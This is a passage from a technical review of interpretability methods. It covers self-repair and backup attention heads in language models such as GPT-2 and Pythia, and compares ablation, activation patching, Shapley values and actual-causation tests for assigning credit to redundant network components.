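Here "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ is the slope. A negative slope means that the component contributes more as the core's signal weakens. For example, the fitted contribution of neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma, averaged over true and false statements, is −0.94 in the intact model, −0.22 at the halfway point and +0.51 when the core's signal is fully reversed. An ordinary ablation would make this neuron look like a dormant backup that had become active, but the graded test shows that its opposition fades steadily and eventually becomes support.

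Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, and the other 16 reinforced the core. Lines fitted to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted those at ½ and −½, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Slopes tended to be steeper where a component's input weights lined up with the core's output. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the apparent repair is a response already built into the intact network.

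The researchers repeated the test on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, using 300 pairs of prompts with the two names swapped. This time the core was name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had a slope of −0.886, seven times the next largest. The backup name movers responded much less, with slopes of −0.084 for head 10.2 and −0.018 for 10.10, and no measurable slope for 10.1 or 10.6. Most of the compensation in this experiment therefore came from reduced suppression by head 10.7.

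These results are stronger evidence against a sudden switch than for an exactly straight line. The held-out doses lay between the fitted ones, and both a slightly curved line and simple interpolation predicted them better than the straight line did. The straight line also no longer fits beyond λ = −1. Because the fits use averages over many prompts, a component that switched on abruptly at a different dose on each prompt could still have a smooth average response.

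The scale also shows that ordinary ablations control the size of a disturbance only loosely. Mean ablation put head 9.9 outside the range from −1 to 1 on 8% of prompt pairs, and head 9.6 on 40%. The type of disturbance may explain why Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to LayerNorm rescaling, far below Rushing and Nanda's rough 30%. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, but replacing a neuron's value with its value on a matched statement may not necessarily do so.

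### Removing retrieval heads one by one

If suppressors weaken and backups take over in the same network, their shares of the repair may depend on how many heads have already been removed. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* while removing more and more heads. On the same name-completion task, they zero-ablated retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and raise its logit. For each ablation, they split the repair into the release of copy suppression, the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and the effect of the final normalisation.

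In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from the suppression heads subtracting less, 0.51 from the other components and 0.14 from normalisation. The suppression heads can supply at most 0.41 logits this way, because that is all they subtract in the intact model. When twenty or more heads were removed, the other components supplied at least twice as much repair as the suppression heads did.

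The researchers removed retrieval heads one at a time in Pythia-410M. Over the first ten removals, the net contribution of the remaining components rose and copy suppression fell almost to zero. A head's marginal contribution therefore depends on the removal rate, because a higher rate leaves fewer heads that could replace it and less suppression to partly cancel its effect.

In another experiment, the researchers tested what the later heads respond to by removing the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected later heads, rather than ablating it everywhere. Copy-suppression heads suppressed less, as they had under full ablation. Backup heads' contributions hardly changed or fell slightly. Losing that direct input is therefore not enough to make the backup heads compensate, which seems to depend on wider changes in the network.

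Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models of different sizes, trained on the same data in the same order. They silenced or weakened retrieval heads to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, and measured how far the logit difference fell. They then repeated the ablation while holding the main backup heads and the copy-suppression heads at their normal outputs.

| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with backup and suppression heads held fixed |
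|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.728 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 0.815 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.464 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.770 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.905 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 1.018 |

Removing the retrieval heads slightly improved performance in the three smallest models, so the heads would seem mildly harmful if judged by ablation. In the largest model, the damage was about two thirds of the contribution removed. Preventing the selected heads from adjusting increased the damage at every size, although at 1.4B it also reduced the contribution removed to 0.707.

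Part of the difference comes from suppression. The copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model, so the 12B model has less suppression to release. Release also shrank with size in OPT, a separate model family. On this task, ablation therefore understates the contribution of retrieval heads most severely in small models, which researchers have studied in most detail.

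### Scoring the same head from both ends

A researcher can also measure the gap without tracing its causes, by testing each head in an intact network and again in a disrupted one. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues did this for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026). They used 1,000 indirect object identification prompts, each paired with a prompt that has the same structure but three unrelated names.

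Their patching score, also called a noising score, starts from the original prompt. They replace one head's output with its output on the counterpart and record how far the logit difference falls. The restored-alone score, or denoising score, starts from the counterpart. They insert the head's output from the original prompt and record how far the logit difference rises. The two are related by

patching score = restored-alone score + interaction

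The interaction between the head and the rest of the model is calculated from four runs. It equals the logit difference with both restored to their original state, minus the value with only the head restored, minus the value with only the rest restored, plus the value with neither restored. A negative interaction means that the head adds less to the logit difference when the rest of the model is working normally.

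| Head | Role | Restored alone (rank) | Patching (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 (3) | 0.378 (10) | −0.443 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | 0.309 (5) | 0.177 (15) | −0.132 |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | 0.257 (6) | 0.110 (21) | −0.146 |
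| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Detects repeated sequences | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |

Head 9.9 has by far the largest effect when restored alone, but patching measures only 11% of that effect. Patching out head 9.6 raises the logit difference, so patching ranks it third from the bottom even though it copies the right name. Together, the three name movers score 4.48 when restored alone and 0.20 when patched out.

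The four backup heads in the table are the ones that behave most like name movers. They fall from ranks 4–12 to ranks 15–128. Their negative interactions do not by themselves show that they stand in for the name movers, because the patching scores of three of them hardly change when the name movers are also ablated.

Restoring each head alone creates the opposite problem. Heads 8.6 and 5.5 help the model use the repetition of "John". The counterpart prompt has no repeated name, and the heads that would normally act on this information are processing other names. Both heads therefore score close to zero, although patching ranks them first and second. A researcher who relied on these scores would find the name movers but miss most of the heads that direct them.

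Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings on other tasks and models, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the orders are identical. For the prompts above, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. On the Greater-Than task, in which the model must complete a date range with a later year, it was 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

The agreement depends heavily on the counterpart prompt. When the researchers only swapped the two names, the correlation for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small rose to 0.919. On a grammar task whose counterparts changed one word from singular to plural, the correlation reached 0.996. The researchers prove that the interaction is limited by how far the change of prompt moves the head's output, how far it moves everything that bypasses the head, and how strongly the later computation curves between those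 states. If the later effects simply add, the interaction is zero.

This explains why small prompt changes make the problem seem to disappear. It also casts doubt on tests that run attribution methods on transformers compiled from short programs. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction was practically zero for every component, so testing a method on those 99 would not show how it handles the interaction.

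The problem also affects MLP layers. On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, mean-ablating MLP layer 1 lowered the margin for the right years by 0.374, and ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the 0.891 sum of the separate drops, because each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other.

### How the two scores relate to the Shapley average

The patching score is a leave-one-out, or last-in, score in which turning a head "off" means replacing its output with its output on the counterpart prompt. Every other head stays on and can change its output in response. The restored-alone score resembles, but does not exactly match, the first-in score, which is at the other end of the Shapley average.

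The prompt stays the same as heads switch on and off to form different coalitions. The restored-alone test changes the prompt, so the token vectors and MLP layers also carry information about the wrong names. This affects both the head's surroundings and the paths that bypass it.

The test also inserts an output that the head produced in the intact model. When head 9.9 produced that output, the S-inhibition heads had already steered its attention towards "Mary". If 9.9 were the only active head in a coalition, it would lack this steering and would favour "Mary" less. Its score of 2.575 therefore includes some of the earlier heads' contribution and is probably larger than a true first-in score.

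Later heads have the opposite effect because they can respond to the restored output. For example, head 10.7 can suppress the name that head 9.9 has promoted. In a first-in measurement, head 10.7 would stay off.

Even exact end points would not determine the Shapley value, because 142/144 of the weight is on coalitions in which some of the other heads are on and some are off. The midpoint of head 9.9's two scores, 1.43, may therefore differ from its Shapley value.

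## How Shapley divides credit between a primary component and its backup

The smallest game with a backup has two players, a primary P and a backup B. The primary achieves full performance alone, and the backup adds nothing while the primary is working. Without the primary, the backup restores a fraction b of the performance:

v(∅) = 0, v({P}) = 1, v({B}) = b, v({P, B}) = 1

If P joins first, it adds 1 and B then adds 0. If B joins first, it adds b and P adds the remaining 1 − b. The Shapley values are the averages over these two orders:

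φ(P) = ½ × [1 + (1 − b)] = 1 − b/2

φ(B) = ½ × [0 + b] = b/2

The leave-one-out scores are 1 − b for the primary and 0 for the backup.

| b | Shapley, primary | Shapley, backup | Leave-one-out, primary | Leave-one-out, backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Leave-one-out subtracts the backup's whole ability, b, from the primary's score and credits it to neither component. The Shapley value subtracts half of b and credits that half to the backup. All of the backup's credit comes from states in which the primary is missing, so its expected contribution at removal rate t is bt.

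A perfect backup therefore gets the same credit as the primary, although it did nothing in the intact run. Coalition values record what each set of components can achieve, but not which component produced the result. When b = 1, the four values are the same as those of two exact duplicates, so any score that uses only these values and treats the components alike must give both the same credit. Measuring the values more precisely would not change this.

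The primary's share of the credit shrinks as backups are added. Suppose there are k backups, where any one restores b and the others then add nothing. The primary adds 1 if it joins before all of them and 1 − b otherwise, so its Shapley value is 1 − bk/(k + 1). Each backup gets b/(k + 1). With eight backups and b = 0.9, the primary gets 0.2 and the backups get 0.1 each, or 0.8 in total. As k grows, the primary's Shapley value falls towards its leave-one-out score.

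### The game in GPT-2 small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues published measurements that fit this two-player game for each of the eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small. In each game, one player is the group of three name movers and the other is a single backup head. All other heads stay active and can respond to the ablations.

For each backup head, the researchers measured how much patching it out lowered the logit difference, first with the three name movers intact and then with all three already patched out. These are the head's marginal contributions to the only two sets it can join in this game, so its Shapley value is their average. The paper doesn't give Shapley values, so those in the last column were calculated for this report from the paper's figures.

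| Head | Contribution with name movers intact | Contribution with name movers ablated | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | +0.05 | +0.31 | 0.18 |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | +0.24 | −0.06 |
| 10.6 | +0.18 | +0.27 | 0.23 |
| 11.9 | +0.05 | +0.11 | 0.08 |
| 9.7 | +0.34 | +0.36 | 0.35 |
| 10.1 | +0.11 | +0.13 | 0.12 |
| 10.10 | +0.11 | +0.10 | 0.11 |
| 9.0 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Head 10.2 most resembles the backup in the simple game. It contributes little in the intact model and six times as much once the name movers are removed. Leave-one-out would give it almost no credit, while the Shapley value gives it a moderate score of 0.18.

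Head 11.2's effect changes more than that of any other head in the table. It pushes the model towards the wrong name when the name movers are working and towards the right one when they are not. These effects nearly cancel in the average, so its Shapley value of −0.06 is close to that of head 9.0, which has almost no effect in either state.

Heads 10.1, 10.10, 9.0 and 9.7 barely change. Head 9.7 still has the highest Shapley value of the eight, because it helps about equally in both states. A high Shapley value is therefore not evidence that a head acts as a backup. The backup label is also imprecise, since Wang and colleagues found that the exact choice of backup heads made little difference to how their circuit behaved.

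The scores also depend on what counts as a player. If the other player is head 9.9 alone, patching it out changes head 11.2's contribution by only 0.01, and the Shapley value of 11.2 is −0.36 instead of −0.06. The contribution of 11.2 changes sign only when all three name movers are patched out.

The contribution of the negative name mover 10.7 rises by 1.52, from −1.25 to +0.27, which is more than the total rise of 1.06 for all eight backups. Its Shapley value in the same two-player game would be −0.49, which doesn't show that the contribution changes from negative to positive.

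These values describe a mostly intact network, because the other seven backups stay active and may perform part of the same function. A Shapley value over all 144 heads would also cover states in which many heads are missing.

### Two rock throwers

Philosophers and computer scientists call it preemption when one cause keeps another from acting. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy had not thrown. Her throw therefore fails the "but-for" test, which an event passes only if the outcome would have been different without it. Leave-one-out ablation is the same test.

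In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) identified backup heads and the Hydra effect as cases of preemption. He argued that ablation would find the primary, but would find the backup only if the researcher ablated the primary first. In the two-player game, whether ablation finds the primary depends on b. If the backup is nearly perfect, the primary's leave-one-out score is close to zero and ablation misses both.

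The theory of actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event, gives all the credit to Suzy. Its usual test comes from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, set out its three conditions for a candidate cause:

- The candidate cause and the outcome both occurred.
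- There is some set of other variables, called witnesses, such that changing the candidate while holding the witnesses at their actual values changes the outcome.
- No smaller part of the candidate passes the same test.

The set of witnesses may be empty, in which case the definition reduces to the but-for test. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) applies the definition to the rock throwers by including a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the intact bottle. Billy's rock did not, because Suzy's had already broken the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle without it, whichever facts we hold at their actual values.

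The same test works in the network. The researcher saves the backup's output from the intact run, then ablates the primary while holding the backup at that output. In the simple game, performance falls from 1 to 0 whatever b is, because the backup cannot respond. Ablating the backup changes nothing, because the primary is still working. The primary therefore scores 1 and the backup scores 0.

This answer needs information that coalition values do not contain. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) shows that the theory singles out Suzy only if the model is detailed enough. In a simpler model, the bottle shatters if either child throws, so the two throws are symmetrical. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) concludes that separating them requires a variable whose value depends on which throw was the actual cause. Coalition values are like the simpler model, since they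 record only which components are on and how well the network performs, and leave out the variable needed here, the backup's output in the intact run.

### Who did the work and who could have done it

Some researchers disagree that only Suzy is responsible. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, treat responsibility as a game in which a group scores 1 if its members could have prevented the outcome by acting differently. Suzy and Billy could have saved the bottle only if both had acted differently, so the Shapley value gives each of them half the responsibility.

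Baier and colleagues object to holding Billy's miss fixed, because the miss is not an action anyone could have chosen. They also replace the children with two assassins who, unaware of each other, shoot the same person at the same moment. Physics may determine which bullet arrives first, but Baier and colleagues would hold both assassins responsible.

The assassin example is persuasive partly because both assassins intended to kill. Attention heads have no intentions, so this reason for equal blame does not apply to them. The objection to holding the miss fixed is more relevant, because a network would not normally enter a state in which its name movers are gone but its backups still behave as if the name movers were present. Ordinary ablation also creates artificial states, but it lets the rest of the network respond.

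Lawyers face a similar problem when they divide compensation among several wrongdoers. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, discuss two people who carelessly start separate fires that merge and destroy a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. Under the but-for test, neither person caused the harm, which Ferey and Dehez say violates common sense. They argue that a person can contribute to harm without being necessary for it, and they propose the Shapley value as a benchmark for dividing the damages.

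The two fires are duplicates because both burned the house, so equal shares describe both what each fire did and what each could have done. With preemption, what a cause did can differ from what it could have done.

Urbaniak and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fictional bank that rejects every woman and checks credit scores only for men. Alice, who has bad credit, is refused. Changing only her credit would not have helped, and neither would changing only her gender, because the bank would then have checked her credit and refused her. The paper reports that SHAP and similar methods tend to split responsibility about evenly between her gender and her credit. The even split follows from the Shapley formula if Alice is compared with a man who has good credit, since either difference alone is enough for a refusal.

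But the bank never looked at Alice's credit score. If we hold fixed that she did not fail a credit check, changing her gender would get her the loan, so her gender caused the refusal. That is the right answer if Alice asks why the bank refused her. If she asks what would have to be different for her to get the loan under the same policy, both her gender and her credit score matter.

When a primary component has a backup, actual causation identifies which one produced the output in a particular run. The Shapley value is closer to measuring which one could produce it, because it gives credit for ability in states that did not occur. But it is an average rather than a direct measure of ability, so a perfect backup has a Shapley value of only half even though it could do the whole job. An explanation of an output should credit the primary, but anyone who wants to disable the behaviour has to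 disable the backup too.

### Averaging over witnesses

Testing for actual causation means checking whether any set of witnesses reveals an effect, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the size of the model. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) presents an algorithm that finds every actual cause in a causal model without loops. However, in a benchmark by Urbaniak and colleagues, exact search ran out of time at 17 variables. For comparison, GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads.

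Urbaniak and colleagues instead draw sets of witnesses at random and average the results. This makes the calculation feasible for larger models, but it can miss an effect that only a few sets reveal, or dilute it among many sets that reveal nothing. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, adapted the idea to language models as the witness-integrated set effect, or WISE. For the version that measures damage, the procedure is as follows:

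1. Take a prompt and an alternative version of it. For indirect object identification, a third name replaces the second mention of the subject.
2. Draw a set of heads and replace their outputs with those from the alternative prompt.
3. Draw witnesses from the components downstream of those heads, and hold them at their outputs from the original prompt.
4. Let every other component respond, and record how far the logit difference falls.
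5. Repeat with other sets of heads and witnesses, and average the falls.

To score a head, the researchers take each set size and subtract the average fall for sets without the head from the average fall for sets with it. They then average these differences over the set sizes.

Without witnesses, this method is closely related to the Shapley value. Let A_k be the average fall when the patched set has k heads including head i, and B_k the average fall when it has k heads excluding i. The Shapley value is the average of A_(k+1) − B_k for k from 0 to n − 1. Rearranging the terms gives

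φ(i) = D/n + (1/n) × Σ over k from 1 to n − 1 of (A_k − B_k)

where D is the fall from patching all n heads. The first term is the same for every head. If the researchers pin no witnesses and give every size from 1 to n − 1 equal weight, WISE therefore ranks heads in exactly the same order as the Shapley value. Any difference in order then comes from the witnesses.

The primary-and-backup game shows what the witnesses do. Suppose that when the researchers patch only the primary, they pin the backup with probability q. The average fall is 1 if they pin it and 1 − b if they do not, or 1 − b(1 − q) overall. Patching the backup alone causes no fall, and patching both causes a fall of 1. The formula above then gives

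primary: 1 − b(1 − q)/2

backup: b(1 − q)/2

These are the Shapley values at q = 0, while at q = 1 the primary gets all the credit, as in the theory of actual causation. Intermediate values of q give a mixture of the two, so a WISE score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the researchers pinned witnesses.

*Slaying the Hydra* reports a reversal of this kind in GPT-2 small. Under ordinary patching, the backup name movers scored 0.74 and the primary name movers 0.14. Adding witnesses, which prevent other heads from compensating, restored the expected order, with the primaries at 1.16 and the backups at 0.60.

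The backups still scored well above the zero that a dormant backup would receive. One likely reason is that some of them are not dormant. In the earlier measurements, for example, heads 9.7 and 10.6 helped noticeably in the intact model, although those measurements used a different kind of alternative prompt.

Pinning can also hide a component's effect. If the researchers patch an S-inhibition head and pin the name movers it steers, the name movers cannot respond to the lost signal, and much of the head's effect disappears. A useful witness set for this head would pin the backups but leave the name movers free. Random draws include both sets that reveal the head's effect and sets that hide it.

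### Learning a ranking

Scoring each head with WISE requires many sampled sets, which is too slow for large models. *Slaying the Hydra* therefore introduces JuntaLearner, a method that learns which sets are worth testing. It gives each head a number that controls how likely the head is to be in the next set. At each step, it draws several sets, patches them, and adjusts the numbers to favour the sets that do the most damage.

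The sets start large and shrink, from 20 heads to 1 in the default run for GPT-2 small. Large sets can contain both a primary head and its backups, which reveals their joint effect, and smaller sets help separate their individual effects. The final ranking depends on how strongly and consistently the training steps favoured each head.

The researchers tested the rankings on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used three measures:

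- Kill is the performance lost when they patch the top-ranked heads, as a share of the loss from patching all heads.
- Faithfulness is the performance that remains when they patch every head except the top-ranked ones, on a scale where 1 matches the intact model.
- Net is the kill score minus the average damage to other tasks.

Each measure is an average over circuits of different sizes, with extra weight on small ones. The baselines include ordinary patching of one head at a time, EAP, which is a faster approximation of this patching, and MAttr, another method that learns a ranking.

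| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one default per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The default version is barely ahead of ordinary patching. The tuned version does better, but the comparison favours it because the researchers picked the highest-scoring settings for each task and measure. JuntaLearner's clearest advantage is speed on the largest model. Training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest Llama task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was slower than patching.

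Starting with large sets and shrinking them gave better predicted scores on every model than training on one head at a time, which supports the use of sets. These results are not evidence that witnesses improve rankings, because none of the three default versions pin any witnesses.

In the researchers' training runs, pinning all available witnesses lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. The kill test may partly explain this, since it lets the remaining heads compensate. To score well on it, a ranking must place effective backups near the top along with the primaries, even if the backups did nothing in the intact run.

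On Qwen3, pinning all witnesses lowered the kill and faithfulness scores but raised the net score. Versions with pinned witnesses had the best net scores on all five tasks. The researchers suggest that Qwen3 may have many backup heads that serve several tasks, but they did not test this.

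## Whether shared credit reveals redundancy or hides it

Two exact duplicates each have a Shapley value of one half, and so do a primary component and a perfect backup. Leave-one-out gives all four components zero. Some researchers see this nonzero score as the main advantage of the Shapley value, because it shows that these components matter. Others object that a component with no substitute can also get a score of one half.

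### What a positive score guarantees

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky take the view that shared credit reveals redundancy. They argue that a Shapley value of zero supports conclusions that a leave-one-out score of zero does not, and they appeal to the null player axiom. Strictly, that axiom says only that a component that never matters gets zero. The converse, that a component with a value of zero never matters, holds if adding a component never lowers performance. The Shapley value is then an average of changes in performance that are all zero or more, so it can be zero only if they are all zero.

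Under the same condition, if removing a group from the intact network lowers performance, at least one member of the group has a Shapley value above zero. Removing the members one at a time must lower performance at some step. The component removed at that step makes a positive marginal contribution to some set, so its Shapley value is positive. Leave-one-out doesn't guarantee this, as duplicates show.

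The guarantee does not cover the size of the score. If a behaviour needs all 144 heads of a model, each head's Shapley value is only 1/144 of the total. The guarantee also fails when components can do harm. Head 11.2 of GPT-2 small, which helps in one state and hurts in another, has a Shapley value close to zero when paired with the name movers.

Biologists face the same choice when they disable genes to learn the genes' functions. Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008) suspected that interactions and redundancies would make single knockouts misleading. In *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, they used a method based on the Shapley value and multiple knockouts to measure how misleading single knockouts are.

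All of this supports the claim that Shapley values reveal the importance of components that have substitutes, but it leaves open whether the values also reveal that the substitutes exist.

### Three pairs with the same scores

In *Redundancy-aware unsupervised ranking based on game theory* (2022), Balestra, Maj and colleagues used Shapley values to rank overlapping sets of genes. Redundant sets had similar values and ended up close together in the ranking. To spread them out, the researchers ranked the highest-scoring set first, recomputed the values of the rest, and subtracted a penalty for overlap with the sets already ranked. They had to measure the overlap separately because the Shapley values did not show it.

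Three pairs of components illustrate the difficulty. Each pair has a performance of 1 when both members are active and 0 when neither is. In the additive pair, each active member adds 0.5. In the OR pair, either member alone is enough for a performance of 1. In the AND pair, performance is 0 unless both members are active.

| Pair | Performance with one member | Leave-one-out | First-in | Shapley |
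|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |

Ablating one component removes half the performance in the first pair, none in the second and all of it in the third, yet each component's Shapley value is ½ in all three pairs. This follows from efficiency and symmetry, as it did for duplicates, so any other score that satisfies both axioms also fails to distinguish the pairs.

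*Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) explains why the three cases have the same Shapley values. For two players, it splits the total into what only one of them supplies (the unique part), what either could supply (the redundancy) and what they supply only together (the synergy). A player's Shapley value is its unique part plus half the redundancy and half the synergy. The additive pair is entirely unique, the OR pair entirely redundant and the AND pair entirely synergistic, so each player gets ½ in all three cases. The leave-one-out score is the unique part plus all of the synergy, and the first-in score is the unique part plus all of the redundancy.

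*Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (2019) reports the same limitation for a method that divides the information several predictors give about an outcome. If two predictors carry the same bit, the method credits each with half a bit. It has no separate term for redundancy, so it cannot distinguish this case from another that also produces an equal split.

### Why substitutes and complements can look alike

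Symmetry accounts for the three pairs, but the problem extends to components that are not interchangeable. The general reason is that every game has a dual with the same Shapley values. The dual of v is

d(S) = v(N) − v(N∖S)

The coalition value v(S) is the performance with only S active, while d(S) is the performance lost when S is removed from the intact network. *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) describes the same distinction for votes. A coalition wins the original game if it can pass a proposal, and it wins the dual game if it can block everyone else from passing one.

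To see that the Shapley values agree, take a component i and a set S that does not contain it. In the dual, i's marginal contribution to S is

d(S ∪ {i}) − d(S) = v(N∖S) − v(N∖(S ∪ {i}))

The right-hand side is i's marginal contribution in the original game to all the components outside S ∪ {i}. If S has s members, that other set has n − 1 − s. Replacing s with n − 1 − s only swaps the two factorials in the numerator of the Shapley weight, s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. The two games therefore average the same contributions with the same weights. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) describe this in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* as two procedures, one that adds players to an empty set and one that removes them from the full set.

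The OR and AND pairs are duals of each other. Let v(S) be 1 if S contains at least one member of a group T, and 0 otherwise. Then the dual d(S) is 1 exactly when no member of T is outside S, so S must contain all of T, which is the AND game. This holds for a group of any size, so three duplicates have the same Shapley values as three components that are all needed, ⅓ each.

Duality also swaps the removal rates t and 1 − t, so the leave-one-out and first-in scores change places, as they do in the table. The Shapley value, which averages over all rates, and the Banzhaf value, which uses a rate of one half, do not change.

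The components can also be unequal, as in the primary-and-backup game, where the backup alone restores a fraction b of the performance. In the dual of this game, the first component achieves 1 − b alone, the second achieves nothing alone, and together they achieve 1. The second component is now an assistant, which adds b when its partner is active and nothing otherwise. With b = 0.9, both games give the first component 0.55 and the second 0.45, even though removing the backup from the intact network leaves performance unchanged and removing the assistant reduces it by 90%.

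*Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008) lists the rule that the dual of a convex game is concave, and vice versa. A player adds more to larger coalitions in a convex game, as complements do, and less in a concave game, as substitutes do. Every network of pure substitutes therefore has a dual made of complements with the same Shapley values.

In the gene rankings, for example, Balestra and colleagues count a gene towards a coalition's value only if the coalition includes every gene set that contains it. Counting the gene if the coalition includes any such set would instead measure how many genes the coalition covers. These two games are duals, and in both the Shapley value splits each gene's credit equally among the sets that contain it. But a set's leave-one-out score counts all of its genes in the first game and only the genes found in no other set in the second.

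In voting theory, this indifference between passing and blocking is an advantage, since a measure of power might reasonably give the two equal weight. Abe uses it as one of the axioms that single out the Shapley value for voting games. In ablation research, however, researchers often want to distinguish a component's ability to produce a behaviour alone from its ability to stop it.

Other ways of dividing the total can treat a game and its dual differently. Herin and colleagues use the proportional value, which for two players divides the total in proportion to what each achieves alone. In the primary-and-backup game, it gives the primary 1/(1 + b) and the backup b/(1 + b). In the dual, it divides the total in proportion to the leave-one-out scores, so the primary gets everything for any b below 1.

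They chose the dual version because of a flaw in Shapley values for model inputs that statisticians call "Shapley's joke". If a model's output equals its first input, and a second, unused input has a correlation of ρ with the first, the unused input still gets a share of ρ²/2. The dual version gives the unused input zero, but it would still give ½ to each member of all three pairs because it satisfies efficiency and treats interchangeable players alike.

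### A proposition about identical models

In *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems*, Lei You (2026) states the objection as a formal proposition that the Shapley value cannot detect redundancy. The players are whole models, and an operator wants to know whether one of them can be retired. Two models that give identical outputs on every input form an OR pair, so each has a Shapley value of ½, although the operator could retire either one without loss.

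In the proposition, a model is redundant if sending each query to one of its peers, chosen at random with fixed probabilities, would reproduce its expected output. The remainder left by the best such mixture, which You calls the peer-inexpressible residual, is then zero. Each of the two identical models is redundant in this sense as long as the other stays. The measure does not show that an operator who retires both will lose their output entirely.

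The example proves that a positive Shapley value is no evidence against redundancy. By duality, the OR and AND pairs have identical lists of Shapley values, so no rule that uses only these values can pick out the duplicates, even if it uses the whole list.

The residual measures how unusual a model's behaviour is, not how useful it is. In a simulation with a dominant model, its clone and a niche specialist, the clone had a high Shapley value but almost no residual. The specialist had the largest residual but a low Shapley value, because it added little to performance.

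This definition would suit duplicates inside a network better than backups. In the intact network, a dormant backup's output differs from the primary's, so the two would look dissimilar even if the backup could take over completely. The comparison would have to include states in which the primary is missing. Test conditions made a large difference in You's work on language models. DistilBERT, a small language model, had a clear residual relative to four other models on normal sentences, but a much smaller one when the test hid a moderate share of the words.

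### Taking the minimum instead of the average

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) takes the smallest of the marginal contributions that the Shapley value averages. Zheng and Raskutti use it to choose inputs for a statistical model, where an input is redundant if it adds nothing once all the others are available.

Their example is a chain of three inputs. X₂ is X₁ plus random noise, X₃ is X₂ plus noise, and the outcome Y is X₃ plus noise. X₁ and every noise term have a variance of 1. Anyone who knows X₃ learns nothing more about Y from the other two. An input's marginal contribution is how much it reduces the squared error in predicting Y.

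| Order | X₁ adds | X₂ adds | X₃ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₃, X₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X₂, X₁, X₃ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₂, X₃, X₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₃, X₁, X₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X₃, X₂, X₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Average (Shapley)** | **2/6** | **5/6** | **11/6** |
| **Minimum** | **0** | **0** | **1** |

All three inputs have positive Shapley values, but only X₃ has a positive minimum.

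The method depends on null monotonicity, which means that an input that adds nothing to a set also adds nothing to any larger set containing that set. When this holds and no contribution is negative, Zheng and Raskutti prove that the minimum is zero exactly when the leave-one-out score is zero.

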